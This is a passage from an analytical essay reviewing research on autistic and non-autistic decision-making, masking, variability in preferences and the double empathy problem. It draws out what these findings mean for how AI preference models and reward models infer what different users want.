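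Morsanyi and Hamilton (2023), in *The Development of Intuitive and Analytic Thinking in Autism*, recruited their adult groups from the same university courses because autistic volunteers in earlier studies might simply have known more mathematics. Autistic students answered 62 per cent of the questions correctly and non-autistic students 59 per cent. Among adolescents the figures were 24 and 21 per cent. *Autistic people differ from non-autistic people subjectively, but not objectively* (Bastan, Beck and Surtees, 2024) reports a difference in the unexpected direction. The 24 autistic adults gave a median of four tempting wrong answers out of seven, against two for the 24 adults in the comparison group.

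These findings do not overturn the decoy result, because the widget question has a correct answer, whereas choosing between USB drives involves a preference. Someone could be as likely as anyone to say "100 minutes" and still judge each drive on its own merits. Farmer and colleagues had already found that slower decisions did not explain their result, and suggested instead that autistic people are less affected by context. Morsanyi and Hamilton caution that differences between the groups may depend on the task. The null results do count against the idea that autistic people are more rational in general, and so against a designer assuming that autistic users are more consistent at everything.

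The evidence on framing has also become more mixed. *Autism Shapes How Words vs. Numbers Drive Risk Decisions* (Neuroscience News, 2026) describes a University of Tokyo study in which positive or negative wording influenced autistic adults' decisions about risk more than the percentages they inferred from that wording.

The best recent support for enhanced rationality comes from *Autism-associated learning patterns show reduced credit assignment to outcome-irrelevant features* (Ben-Artzi, Rozenkrantz and Shahar, 2026). It was a preregistered adversarial collaboration, a study designed to test competing predictions. Participants chose between abstract shapes to win rewards. The shapes switched sides at random, so a shape's position did not affect its chance of being rewarded. One hypothesis was that autistic people would learn more from position because they take in more irrelevant information,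 and the other was that they would learn less from it.

*Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* reports that non-autistic participants tended to return to the side that had just been rewarded, even after long practice and even though the researchers had clearly told everyone to ignore position. Autistic participants did this substantially less. Across the whole sample, people with more autistic traits also learned less from position.

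In this task, the autistic participants' choices depended more on the feature that mattered. The task was unusually simple, with a single relevant feature that never changed. Bar-Ilan University's *Your Brain Is Probably Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2026), an account of the study for general readers, notes that strict filtering may be a disadvantage when rules suddenly change or indirect signals matter.

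Other studies suggest that changing rewards do cause difficulty. *Modeling flexible behavior in childhood to adulthood shows age-dependent learning mechanisms* (2020) found less effective learning in autistic people in every age group. Both groups of adults gave too much weight to recent results, but autistic adults did so more. On the model's scale, where 0.85 was ideal and lower numbers meant more weight on recent results, autistic adults averaged 0.52 and non-autistic adults 0.59.

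In *Adapted to explore*, Yechiam, Arshavsky and colleagues gave autistic adolescents and matched controls six decision tasks. The groups differed in how often they switched between options in one of the tasks, a gambling game, and the researchers considered whether autistic people have a style of thinking that favours exploration. *Do autistic individuals show atypical performance in probabilistic learning?* compared 52 autistic and 52 non-autistic adults. The two groups did equally well at finding the one cue that mattered, but differed when they had to combine several weakly informative cues.

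An observer can mistake differences in learning for differences in β. Suppose a woman switches restaurants after one bad meal because she gives recent experience a lot of weight. An observer who assumes she learns slowly will think she still believes the old restaurant is better. The observer will then treat her switch as an error and underestimate β, although she chose the restaurant she believed was best.

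### Why a weak preference can look like noise

Most of these experiments give everyone the same reward and treat it as equally valuable to everyone. Robinson and Chase (2017), in *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders*, describe a model that drops this assumption by adding a number for how much a person cares about rewards. Call it ρ. After each result r, which is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the person updates the value of the option she chose:

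Q ← Q + α(ρr − Q)

α is her learning rate, which sets how far one result moves her estimate. If every Q starts at zero, doubling ρ doubles every later Q. The Boltzmann rule uses only the product of β and Q, so a person with β = 1 and ρ = 2 will make every choice with the same probabilities as a person with β = 2 and ρ = 1. However long they play, researchers can't tell from their choices which of them is more reliable and which cares more about winning. Researchers often set ρ to 1 for everyone, so any difference in how much people care appears as a difference in β.

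Caring less about finding a cartoon puppy can't by itself explain Katabi and Shahar's result, because the same puppy was the reward for all three choices and the students with ADHD fell behind only on the first. Impatience is harder to rule out. If rewards lose value faster with distance for people with ADHD, the puppy will be worth less to them when they choose a house than when they choose a chest. The fitted model has no discount rate, so this would show up as a low β at the first step. Some studies have found steeper discounting in ADHD, although Hauser and colleagues describe the more recent evidence as mixed.

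Comparing responses to wins and losses can help distinguish a lower β from caring less about wins. A lower β weakens both responses, whereas caring less about wins weakens only the response to wins. *Autistic traits relate to reduced reward sensitivity in learning from point-light displays* (2025) applied this kind of model to people learning from figures made of moving dots. People with more autistic traits had lower fitted sensitivity to wins, but their performance was not reliably different.

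The cause matters when a system has to balance one person's wants against another's. If a user's choices are noisy, the system should scale up her inferred preferences to compensate, but if she cares less, scaling them up would give her too much influence.

### What masking hides

Masking causes a different kind of error, because a person's behaviour may be reliable and still conceal what she wants. Hull, Petrides and colleagues (2017) asked 92 autistic adults to describe their experience of masking in *"Putting on My Best Normal"*. Participants wrote about suppressing autistic behaviour and learning substitutes for it, such as making themselves hold eye contact. Their reasons included fitting in and connecting with other people. Many found masking exhausting, and some felt that it threatened their sense of who they were.

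A woman who masks at a party may dislike the party and still want friends. If so, an observer would be wrong to infer from her behavior that she enjoys the party, and also wrong to conclude, after learning that she was masking, that she would rather be alone.

Hull, Mandy and colleagues (2019) used such accounts to develop the Camouflaging Autistic Traits Questionnaire (CAT-Q). It asks people how far they agree with 25 statements about working around social difficulties, controlling how they appear to others, and trying to fit in, such as by forcing themselves to socialise. In their study, autistic adults scored higher on average, but non-autistic adults also reported some of this behaviour.

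A high questionnaire score alone doesn't identify which choices masking has affected, and the score depends on people noticing what they do. *A Conceptual Analysis of Autistic Masking* (Pearson and Rose, 2021) argues that masking is largely a response to stigma, that calling it a choice can be misleading, and that some of it is unconscious. If so, the questionnaire will miss part of it, and so will a system that simply asks users what they prefer.

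As with the guest who went to parties to avoid disapproval, an observer could predict a masking person's behaviour well and still get her preference backwards. Noisy choices are at least a sign that the model may be missing something, but if she masks successfully every time, the observer will see a strong, consistent preference and be confident about it. If masking at a party leaves her so tired that she cancels lunch with a friend the next day, the observer may also conclude that she dislikes the friend. These are inferences from people's descriptions of masking. Neither of the two studies led by Hull measured how it changes choices.

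### Who is misread, and in which direction

An observer who uses the rule is likely to underestimate how much people with ADHD want something, especially when getting it takes several steps. Suppose a woman with ADHD wants to hear a friend's band, but tickets sell out weeks ahead. If she is less reliable at the first step, she will fail to book more often than other people who want to go just as much, and the observer will take each failure as a sign that she isn't interested. Once she had a ticket, she would go as reliably as anyone. This prediction extrapolates a long way from a game about a puppy, whose steps were seconds apart, but it is easy to test.

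In shops that use decoys, the choice rule gives less accurate estimates of non-autistic people's preferences than of autistic people's. Suppose a customer likes two USB drives equally but picks A 60 per cent of the time when a decoy makes A look better. An observer who assumes β = 1 will infer that she prefers A by ln(60/40), or about 0.4 units. If the shop switches to a decoy that makes B look better, the observer will infer an equally strong preference for B. The display creates both apparent preferences, and it would affect an autistic customer's choices less on average.

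How well the choice rule fits autistic people depends on the situation. It should fit relatively well when they can see the facts about each option and the rewards are stable. When rewards keep changing, an observer who assumes the wrong learning rate may mistake their switching between options for indifference. When they mask, an observer using the rule may infer that they like things they merely put up with.

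These are averages, and the groups overlap heavily. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.6 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen autistic adult would be more consistent than a randomly chosen comparison adult only about two times in three. A diagnosis is therefore a poor substitute for estimating a person's own β. Many people are autistic and also have ADHD, and for them the evidence points in opposite directions. Katabi and Shahar excluded people with additional psychiatric diagnoses, and Morsanyi and Hamilton's autistic participants had no other diagnosis, so neither study can show which tendency would be stronger.

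## The starting guess about what people like

A system that learns preferences has almost no evidence about a new user, so its first estimate of what she likes comes mostly from its prior, the guess it starts with. The prior is usually close to an average over other people, which makes it a poor guide to anyone whose preferences are far from that average. In 2026, researchers reported that autistic teenagers vary more than other people in which foods and activities they like, which would put more of them far from the average.

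People seem to start from a prior too. According to *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, psychologists who model how people infer each other's preferences usually assume that the observer combines prior beliefs with what the other person does. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* builds such a model with the Boltzmann rule, so its human observer is very similar to an inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm. Experiments on how people guess each other's tastes can therefore show what a machine with the same kind of prior would get wrong.

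### Shrinkage towards the average

Suppose a meal-planning app asks users to rate foods from 1 to 6, and the average rating for sushi is 3. A new user loves sushi. Her true rating is 6, but any one rating she gives may be off because of her mood or a careless tap. Say these errors have a variance of 1, where variance is the average squared distance from the true value. The app also needs a prior variance, which is how widely it expects users' true ratings to spread around the average. If the true ratings and the errors both follow bell curves, the best estimate after one rating is

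estimate = average + w × (rating − average), where w = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance).

With a prior variance of 1, w is 1/2. If we ignore the scale's upper limit of 6, her rating will be 6 on average, so the expected estimate is 3 + 1/2 × 3 = 4.5. With a prior variance of 4, w is 4/5 and the expected estimate is 5.4. Statisticians call this pull towards the average "shrinkage". It fades as the app collects more ratings, but with the narrower prior the app needs four ratings of sushi, rather than one, to reach an expected estimate of 5.4.

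Designers accept shrinkage because it reduces error overall. Suppose users' true ratings really do have a variance of 1. If the app relied only on each user's single rating, its average squared error would be 1. If it ignored the ratings and guessed 3 for everyone, the error would also be 1. Combining each rating with the guess reduces the error to 0.5.

Users don't share this benefit equally. For someone whose true rating is 3, the expected squared error falls from 1 to 0.25, but for the sushi lover it rises to 2.5. Using the average makes the app's guesses more accurate for the 92 per cent of users whose true ratings are within about 1.7 points of it, and less accurate for the other 8 per cent.

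Suppose the app uses the same narrow prior for a second group whose average is also 3 but whose true ratings have a variance of 4. Its average squared error for them is 1.25, which is higher than if it had ignored the prior and used their answers alone. Correcting the prior variance to 4 lowers the error to 0.8, still above the 0.5 for the first group. People in a more varied group are harder to predict even when the prior has the correct variance.

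### How much autistic teenagers' tastes vary

In a June 2026 study in *Nature Mental Health*, Shannon Cahalan, Gabriela Rosenblau and colleagues measured this kind of variety. *Unpredictable preferences, not flawed learning, drive social misunderstandings in autism* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's three experiments. In the first, 228 non-autistic adults, 125 non-autistic adolescents and 255 autistic adolescents rated 120 foods and activities on a six-point scale of emoji faces.

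The autistic adolescents' ratings varied much more from person to person than those of either other group. Their average ratings were also higher for candy, art supplies and writing supplies, and lower for salads, vegetables and fitness equipment. A designer could correct for the different averages by giving the system a second set for this group. The extra variety is harder to handle, because no average will be close to most of the group.

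The autistic adolescents were more regular in another respect. Their ratings followed basic categories closely, so someone who loved one kind of fast food tended to rate the others similarly. The researchers interpret this as a sign of behavioural rigidity, a strong desire for sameness. An observer who knew about this pattern could infer a lot about a teenager's ratings of pizza and fries from their rating of a burger. That might recover some of the accuracy lost to the wider spread, but the observer would have to learn about each person separately.

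### Guessing what a teenager likes

In the second experiment, 191 non-autistic adults guessed how much a particular teenager liked each item and saw the real rating after every guess. Ninety-eight of them guessed about non-autistic teenagers and 93 about autistic ones, without knowing who was autistic. The adults who guessed about autistic teenagers made larger errors at first and improved steadily, but they were less accurate overall than the other group.

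In the third experiment, autistic adolescents did the same task. Eighty-three guessed about non-autistic teenagers and 119 about other autistic teenagers. They too were more accurate about non-autistic teenagers, although the researchers had expected them to do better with autistic peers.

To find out how people were guessing, the researchers fitted computer models to the guesses. In the best-fitting models, both groups learned that a teenager liked one item and then adjusted their guesses about other items according to how similar they were to it, rather than treating a whole category alike. *Rethinking the double empathy problem*, the preprint of the study, adds that each group drew on knowledge of its own diagnostic group. Autistic adolescents, for example, started from what autistic adolescents tend to like.

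A difference in spread could explain why this starting point served them better for non-autistic teenagers. Before any feedback, a guesser's average squared error for a group is the variance of that group's ratings plus the squared distance between her starting guess and the group's average. Suppose that ratings of sushi have a variance of 4 among autistic teenagers and 1 among non-autistic teenagers. If she starts from the exact autistic average, and the non-autistic average is one point away, her error will be 4 for autistic teenagers and 1 + 1 = 2 for non-autistic teenagers.

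Cahalan, one of the researchers, gave Dolan the same explanation, saying that the average of autistic people's tastes is a poorer guide to what any one of them likes because their tastes vary so much.

The choice of teenagers may also have contributed. In an abstract for a talk, apparently about an earlier stage of the project, Rosenblau wrote that both groups made smaller errors about "the non-autistic mean profile" (Cognitive Neuroscience Society, *Leveraging social cognitive neuroscience tools to characterize heterogeneity in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, 2024). If the researchers chose non-autistic teenagers because they were close to their group's average, those teenagers' preferences would have been easier to guess than those of most of their peers. The comparison would then exaggerate the difference between the groups.

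The six-point scale probably makes the gap look smaller, since it limits how far off any guess can be. A different set of people guessed about each group of teenagers, so differences between the guessers could explain some of the gap. The gap appeared in both experiments, which is reassuring.

### Why an earlier study found different strategies

Rosenblau had earlier reached a different conclusion about how autistic adolescents make these guesses. *Neurocognitive mechanisms of social inferences in typical and autistic adolescents* (Rosenblau, Korn and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2021) tested 26 non-autistic and 20 autistic adolescents in a brain scanner. Each participant guessed how three peers would rate 40 items each on a ten-point scale and received feedback after every guess. A separate survey of 99 adolescents supplied each item's average rating and showed which items the same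 people tended to like.

The researchers compared seven models of how participants made their guesses. The one that best fitted the non-autistic group combines feedback with the average:

next guess = γ × (current estimate + α × error × similarity) + (1 − γ) × average rating of the next item

Here α is the learning rate, and γ is the weight on what the participant has learned about this peer. Suppose a participant guesses that a peer will rate bananas 5.5, but the peer rates them 9.5, an error of 4. With α = 0.5 and a similarity of 0.5 between bananas and apples, the estimate for apples rises by 1 to 6.5. If the average rating for apples is 7.5 and γ = 0.5, the participant will guess 7.

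This rule is worse for people with unusual tastes than the meal-planning app is. The app gives the average less weight as ratings accumulate, but γ stays the same, so the average pulls the guesser's next guess just as strongly however much feedback she has had about a peer.

The best-fitting model for the autistic group involved no learning from feedback. It predicted a participant's guesses about a peer only from how much the participant liked each item. The researchers concluded that autistic adolescents rely only on their own preferences when they judge what others like.

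Their data don't support so strong a conclusion. The typical error was 2.49 points in both groups, and errors shrank equally over time. Participants who ignored feedback should not have improved unless the later items were easier. The no-learning model also came out best only when the researchers added up its scores over the whole autistic group. When they allowed different people to follow different models, they found no conclusive evidence that the two groups differed in which models they used. Rosenblau and colleagues attribute this to how much the autistic participants varied.

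The groups also differed in how they described the three peers afterwards, a comparison that did not depend on the models. Both groups wrote about the same number of words, but the non-autistic adolescents referred more often to broad categories of things the peers liked and to the peers' personalities. This suggests that the groups had different ways of summarising what they had learned, even though their guesses were equally accurate.

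The 2026 study had about ten times as many autistic guessers as the earlier study, and its researchers could also work out what autistic adolescents like on average. The earlier study had one set of averages, from the survey of 99 adolescents. If its autistic participants started from what autistic people tend to like, none of the seven models could have represented that directly, and the participants' own preferences might have fitted best because they were the closest available substitute. This is only a possible explanation, but it illustrates how someone with a single average can mistake a different starting guess for a failure to learn.

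The newer result isn't entirely settled either. In her 2024 abstract, Rosenblau still reported that autistic teenagers tended to rely more on their own preferences, though she had not finished the modelling. In the 2026 study, the non-autistic guessers were adults and the autistic ones were adolescents. This weakens the claim that autistic and non-autistic people learn in similar ways, since age could be hiding a difference. The age difference matters less for the finding that autistic teenagers are harder to predict, because everyone was guessing about teenagers.

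Similar strategies on average can also hide differences between individuals. Autistic adolescents with more autistic traits used feedback more slowly, and those who were more rigid made larger errors. In another talk at the 2024 symposium, Caroline Charpentier reported a related pattern in two samples of 943 and 352 adults from the general population. People with more autism-like traits were less inclined to work out another person's goal, but copied that person's actions as much as others did.

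Some autistic participants in the 2026 study found the task too demanding to finish, so the results provide little evidence about people who would struggle with it. Only 55 of the autistic participants in the main tasks were girls, too few to detect reliable differences between girls and boys.

### Whether the result supports the double empathy problem

The researchers and their university have drawn opposite conclusions about the double empathy problem, Milton's thesis that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. In the preprint, the researchers describe their results as "contradicting the Double Empathy Problem with respect to social learning". George Washington University's press release, *GW Study Provides New Insights into How Autistic and Non-Autistic People Learn* (2026), presents the same findings as "new evidence" for the thesis. The preprint's title began with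 "Rethinking the double empathy problem", but the journal article's title omits those words.

The preprint's reading fits the data better. If people understood their own group best, non-autistic adults should have been more accurate about non-autistic teenagers, and autistic adolescents about autistic ones. Only the first happened. *Consistently longer silent gaps in autistic speaker pairs across three conversational contexts* points out that the thesis concerns trouble between autistic and non-autistic people, and that we can't assume the same trouble will arise between two autistic people. The thesis therefore gives no reason to expect autistic adolescents to find autistic peers the harder group to predict.

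The autistic adolescents may have done well with non-autistic teenagers because non-autistic tastes vary less. This seems a better explanation than Milton's point that autistic people have to learn how the majority thinks, because the modelling suggests that the adolescents started from what autistic people like.

The university's account of what causes misunderstandings is better supported. If autistic adolescents use feedback much as other people do, a failure to learn from it is unlikely to be the main reason they misjudge people. This counts against the older view that a deficit in autistic people causes the problem. It doesn't show that the two groups misunderstand each other because they see the world differently, since greater variety among autistic people would explain the errors just as well.

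The experiments also test only a small part of Milton's idea. *The social self* quotes his definition of the problem as a "disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors". In these experiments, participants saw numbers and never met the person whose tastes they were guessing, and that person never had to understand the participants in return. Experiments in which people talk to or watch one another test the idea more directly.

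### A reward model that knows only the average

Suppose a reward model learns a single score for each answer and applies it to every user. In the sushi example, this means w is zero, so the model's estimate for the sushi lover stays at 3 whatever she says or does. The model's average squared error for any group is the variance of that group's preferences plus the squared distance between the group's average preference and the model's estimate.

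Recruiting more autistic labellers would bring the model's average closer to the autistic average, which reduces the second part of the error but not the first. Suppose again that the variance is 4 among autistic users and 1 among non-autistic users. A reward model trained only on autistic labellers and used only by autistic people would still have an average squared error of 4, while one trained on and used by only non-autistic people would have an error of 1. Fair representation among labellers would therefore not be enough to serve both groups equally well.

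This conclusion is an inference from the arithmetic. Cahalan and colleagues studied preferences for things like sushi and roller skates, but autistic people may not vary more than others in which chatbot answers they prefer. Researchers could test this by having autistic and non-autistic people rate the same answers and comparing how much the ratings vary within each group.

A system that keeps a separate estimate for each user can do better, but using a user's autism diagnosis could still make its estimate less accurate. Suppose its starting guess for candy is 3, with a prior variance of 1. It raises the guess to 4 for an autistic user because autistic teenagers like candy more on average, but this user dislikes candy and her true rating is 1. After one rating, the expected estimate is 2.5, compared with 2 if the system had not used her diagnosis. If the system had also widened its prior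 variance to 4, the expected estimate would have been 1.6.

The system may not need a diagnosis to do this. If a user's first ten ratings are all far from the average, her eleventh may well be too, and the system can start giving more weight to what she tells it.

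## How well autistic and non-autistic people read each other

The people who guessed teenagers' tastes saw only ratings. In ordinary life, people judge what others want from their movements, facial expressions and speech, and some machines now use the same cues. Milton's double empathy thesis is about everyday encounters, and experiments since 2016 have tested parts of it. Several found that non-autistic people read autistic people less accurately than they read each other. It is much less clear that a mismatch between the two groups causes this difficulty.

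### Harder to read, or harder for some people to read

Suppose non-autistic observers correctly identify 80 per cent of non-autistic people's feelings but only 60 per cent of autistic people's. Autistic people's feelings may be harder for anyone to read, or these observers may be unfamiliar with how autistic people show them. Testing autistic observers can help distinguish these explanations. If autistic people's feelings are harder for anyone to read, autistic observers should also score about 20 points lower with autistic people. If unfamiliarity is the problem, the gap should be smaller or even reversed.

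The comparison comes down to one number:

match effect = (N reads N − N reads A) − (A reads N − A reads A)

Here N stands for non-autistic people, A for autistic people, and each term is an accuracy score. The two brackets are equal, and the match effect is zero, if autistic people are equally hard for everyone to read or if autistic observers are simply worse at reading everybody. The effect is positive only if people have an extra advantage in reading their own group.

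If the problem is a mismatch between autistic and non-autistic people, a company could understand its autistic users better by asking other autistic people to interpret those users' behaviour. This would help much less if autistic people's signals are hard for everyone to read.

### Movement

Psychologists have often studied theory of mind by showing people short films of moving triangles and asking what the triangles are doing to each other. Autistic people tend to give fewer of the expected answers, but non-autistic experimenters made the films. In *Interaction Takes Two*, Edey, Cook and colleagues (2016) had autistic and non-autistic adults make their own. Participants moved two triangles by hand to show one coaxing, mocking, seducing or surprising the other, and then interpreted films made by people from both groups.

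Non-autistic adults were better at interpreting films of moving triangles when the film-makers were also non-autistic, while autistic adults did about equally well with both groups' films. The autistic film-makers had changed the triangles' speed more abruptly. Edey and colleagues proposed that we interpret a movement by relating it to how we would make it ourselves, which would explain why non-autistic viewers struggled with movements unlike their own.

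This explanation seems to imply that autistic viewers should have done best with autistic films, but they did not. Edey and colleagues answered that the autistic participants' movements varied so much that few films resembled any one viewer's own style. The autistic guessers in Cahalan's study faced a similar problem because autistic teenagers' tastes varied.

Edey and colleagues inferred the role of similarity from the difference between the groups. Schuster, Fraser and colleagues measured it directly in the general population in *Kinematics and observer-animator kinematic similarity predict mental state attribution* (2021). Fifty-one people made films on a touchscreen. Another 37 interpreted some of these films and made their own. The researchers calculated each film's average jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and compared it with the jerk in the viewer's own film of the same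 word.

Viewers were more accurate when the two were closer, but the effect was small. Their accuracy on films about mental states fell by 0.38 points for each standard deviation increase in the difference between the two. For comparison, they scored 2.54 points lower on those films than on films of simpler actions, such as following. Most of the similarity effect came from a single word, "mocking".

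Schuster and another team then repeated the comparison between autistic and non-autistic people in two countries for *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults*. Forty-nine adults in the UK and 48 in Japan, about half of them autistic in each country, made films of three interactions that involve mental states (arguing, surprising and teasing) and three that do not (following, searching and dancing). About three months later, participants watched 144 films and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that each film showed each of the six words. Their score was their rating for the right word minus their average rating for the other five.

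The table gives estimated scores for the mental-state films when the viewer and film-maker came from the same country. The same-group figures were calculated from the differences the researchers report.

| Viewer | Film-maker | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-autistic | Non-autistic | 22.6 | 32.1 |
| Non-autistic | Autistic | 15.5 | 32.3 |
| Autistic | Non-autistic | 14.3 | 38.4 |
| Autistic | Autistic | 10.2 | 35.3 |

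In the UK, non-autistic viewers scored about 7 points lower on autistic people's films. The researchers call this a trend because the range of plausible values just includes zero. When they added the action films to the analysis, the gap grew to 8.6 points and the range no longer included zero. The gap was about as large for actions like following as for teasing, so the difficulty was not specific to reading minds.

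The researchers describe this as a replication of Edey and colleagues' result, and for non-autistic viewers it is. But the UK match effect is only 3 points (7.1 − 4.1), with a plausible range from −4.3 to 10.4, and autistic viewers got their lowest scores on autistic films. The autistic films may simply have been harder for everyone, which would explain the UK data about as well as a mismatch between viewers and the people filmed.

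UK viewers, autistic or not, were more accurate when the movements in a film were similar to their own. Their accuracy fell by about 2 points for each standard deviation of difference in jerk. At that rate, jerk could explain the whole 8.6-point gap only if autistic people's films differed from non-autistic viewers' own movements by, on average, over four standard deviations more than other films did, which seems implausible. But jerk is only one measure of movement, and in the 2021 study similarity in acceleration and rotation also predicted accuracy.

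In Japan, non-autistic viewers did equally well with both groups' films, and similarity made no detectable difference. The researchers had expected similarity to matter less there, because earlier work suggests that Japanese people express their inner states less through movement, but they had not expected the gap to disappear. Japanese autistic adults also scored higher than either UK group, which the researchers attribute to a Western task that transfers poorly between cultures rather than to superior ability. The groups also differed in other ways, such as recruitment, with the Japanese autistic participants coming from clinics and the UK ones answering advertisements and mailing lists. Whatever the reason, a designer could not assume from the UK result that a gesture-reading system would have the same trouble with autistic people in Japan.

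### Feelings

Tests that use triangles don't measure how well people read faces or voices. *Do you feel me?* (Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study of photographed expressions, in which non-autistic observers recognised autistic people's emotions less well than non-autistic people's. Autistic observers were equally poor at recognising the autistic expressions, which suggests that those photographs were hard for both groups.

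Cheang and colleagues instead used videos of two autistic and two non-autistic narrators describing events from their lives. The narrators rated how strongly they felt as they spoke. Eighty-one adults from the general population, who did not know which narrators were autistic, then rated the strength of the narrators' feelings from moment to moment. Each viewer's score, called empathic accuracy, was the correlation between the two sets of ratings, so a score of 1 would mean that the viewer's ratings rose and fell exactly with the narrator's.

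Viewers followed the autistic narrators less closely than the non-autistic narrators in accounts of happy events (0.78 against 0.87) and sad events (0.86 against 0.91). They followed both groups equally well in accounts of anger, fear and neutral events. They were also equally good at naming the emotion for both groups. Viewers with more autistic traits did not follow the autistic narrators any better.

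With only two narrators in each group, one person who was hard to read could have produced much of the difference. Cheang and colleagues also did not ask viewers whether they were autistic, so they could not calculate a match effect. In scoring viewers, they used the narrator's own rating as the correct answer. But according to Cheang and colleagues, about half of autistic people have alexithymia, or difficulty identifying their own emotions, and the study did not measure it. If a narrator had it, some of the disagreement with viewers might come from errors in the narrator's own ratings.

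Knowing that someone is autistic may help people read them. For *Empathy and Interest Towards an Autistic Person*, Rum, Genzer and colleagues (2025) filmed a 35-year-old autistic man talking for under two minutes about a relationship that had ended. He also recorded two introductions, only one of which mentioned that he was autistic. The researchers randomly assigned each non-autistic viewer one of the introductions, then asked them how strongly he had felt each of 12 emotions.

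Among 99 students of social sciences and humanities, those who heard the disclosure scored 60.0 out of 100 for accuracy, and the rest scored 57.8. Among 96 science and engineering students, the scores were 61.4 and 58.4, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Among 76 working adults, they were 61.7 and 56.0. Greater effort could explain part of the difference among the working adults, because those who heard the disclosure said they had listened more closely and tried harder. Students reported similar effort whether or not they heard the disclosure.

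The disclosure had a larger effect on people's willingness to work with him. Among the science and engineering students, willingness rose from 3.5 to 5.0 on a 0-to-8 scale, and by about as much among the working adults.

Rum and colleagues did not include a non-autistic storyteller, so we can't tell how much of any gap the disclosure closed. They also didn't test a different personal disclosure. People tend to like those who confide in them, so some of the benefit might have come from hearing him reveal anything personal. The accuracy result also rests on one man telling one story. His viewers may have adjusted their expectations in a way that suited him, and the same adjustment could make them less accurate about someone else.

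The best test so far of how well people read each other's feelings is *Nuances of Double Empathy in Autistic and Non-Autistic People* (2026), which had more storytellers and viewers of both kinds. In it, 141 autistic and 94 non-autistic adults each watched one autistic and one non-autistic storyteller, drawn from a pool of five of each. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the two groups of viewers or between the two groups of storytellers. When viewers tracked how positive or negative the storytellers felt, there was a hint that autistic viewers did relatively better with autistic storytellers, but the effect was very small (0.13 standard deviations) and just missed statistical significance.

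Non-autistic viewers were no more accurate than autistic viewers, but they reported feeling more empathy, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The researchers suggest that autistic people may underestimate their own ability. A study that relied on self-reports would have found an empathy deficit in autistic people that does not appear in the accuracy scores.

### Conversation

The most influential evidence for the double empathy thesis comes from a version of the children's game "Telephone". In *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (2020), Crompton, Ropar and colleagues put 72 adults into nine chains of eight. Three chains were all autistic, three were all non-autistic, and three alternated between the two. A researcher told the first person in each chain a 30-detail story about a bear's surreal adventure, and each person retold it to the next.

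People in the non-autistic chains passed on 12.4 details on average, compared with 13.0 in the autistic chains and 8.9 in the mixed chains. The autistic chains did as well as the non-autistic ones, even though clinicians define autism partly by difficulty with communication.

The mixed chains' losses did not build up in the way we might expect, however. Crompton and colleagues write that details disappeared faster in the mixed chains, but the lines they fitted to the data point the other way:

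- non-autistic chains: details = 22.1 − 2.15 × position
- mixed chains: details = 16.1 − 1.58 × position

The first person in a mixed chain was always non-autistic and heard the story from the researcher, but passed on about 5.5 fewer details than the first person in a non-autistic chain. By the eighth person the gap had shrunk to 1.5, perhaps because there was little left to forget.

All participants knew which kind of chain they were in. Crompton and colleagues suggest that the non-autistic people who started the mixed chains may have felt anxious about talking to an autistic person, or simplified the story to be helpful. If so, autistic listeners missed details they could have understood because the non-autistic speakers left them out. But there were only three of these speakers, and they may just have remembered the story poorly. The researchers tried to allow for the poor start by counting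 details as a share of what the first person had passed on. The mixed chains still averaged less, at 52 per cent, compared with 59 for the non-autistic chains and 64 for the autistic ones.

The small number of chains is a more serious weakness. The study had only three of each kind. Its main analyses treated the eight people in each chain as eight independent results, but they were not independent, because nobody can pass on a detail that the previous person left out.

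Much the same team then ran a far larger test as a registered report, meaning that a journal accepted the plan before they collected any data. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) tested 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, in chains of about six. Each chain passed on a fictional story and a factual passage, and this time the analysis accounted for the links between people in the same chain. The researchers told about two-thirds of participants whether the others in their chain were autistic.

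The researchers had predicted that the mixed chains would do worse, but found no reliable difference between the three kinds of chain for either text. When they compared a model that took the kind of chain into account with one that ignored it, the data favoured the simpler model by a factor of about 8 for the story and 125 for the factual passage. The one unexpected difference was that autistic chains lost details of the story slightly faster than non-autistic chains.

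Crompton and colleagues suggest that their more varied sample may have hidden an effect of neurotype, because people also communicate better with those of a similar age, gender or ethnicity. The participants were also younger than in the first study and may have masked more, though the researchers did not measure masking. Both ideas are plausible, but a simpler explanation is that the first study, with only three chains of each kind, overestimated the effect. The larger study deserves more weight, but it provides little evidence about people with an intellectual disability or people who do not speak. Retelling a passage also involves less give-and-take than ordinary conversation.

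The larger study did find differences in rapport, which participants rated on a scale from 0 to 500. Speakers in non-autistic chains rated it 36 points higher than speakers in mixed chains and 33 points higher than those in autistic chains. For listeners, the same differences were 22 and 21 points, although the second was not quite statistically significant. Listeners who knew whether their partner was autistic reported about 20 points more rapport than those who did not.

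Rapport in the autistic chains was only 2 or 3 points higher than in the mixed chains, a difference the researchers call negligible in their results section. Rapport was lower wherever autistic people took part, whether or not their partners were autistic too. These figures do not support the researchers' later statements that autistic people particularly enjoyed talking to each other and that people preferred to learn from someone of their own neurotype. In the 2020 study, autistic chains had moderately better rapport than mixed ones, but only in people's ratings of the person who had told them the story.

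*Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment* (Wilks, Foster and colleagues, 2025) also found that information passed about equally well along the three kinds of chain, this time with a less verbal task. People in each chain taught each other to twist a puzzle made of 24 wedges into the shape of a dog. The numbers, sites and dates match those of the registered report so closely that the participants appear to be the same people, so the study is not an independent replication.

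Outside observers see a pattern similar to that in the rapport ratings. In *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem*, Jones, Botha and colleagues (2023) showed 102 non-autistic students videos of pairs of men getting to know each other for five minutes, without the students knowing who was autistic. The students rated how smoothly each conversation went on a scale from 1 to 8. The average was 5.1 for two non-autistic men, 4.7 for two autistic men and 4.6 for mixed pairs. Mixed pairs scored reliably lower than non-autistic pairs, but not reliably lower than autistic pairs. The ratings could therefore reflect a dislike of autistic ways of talking as easily as a mismatch between the speakers.

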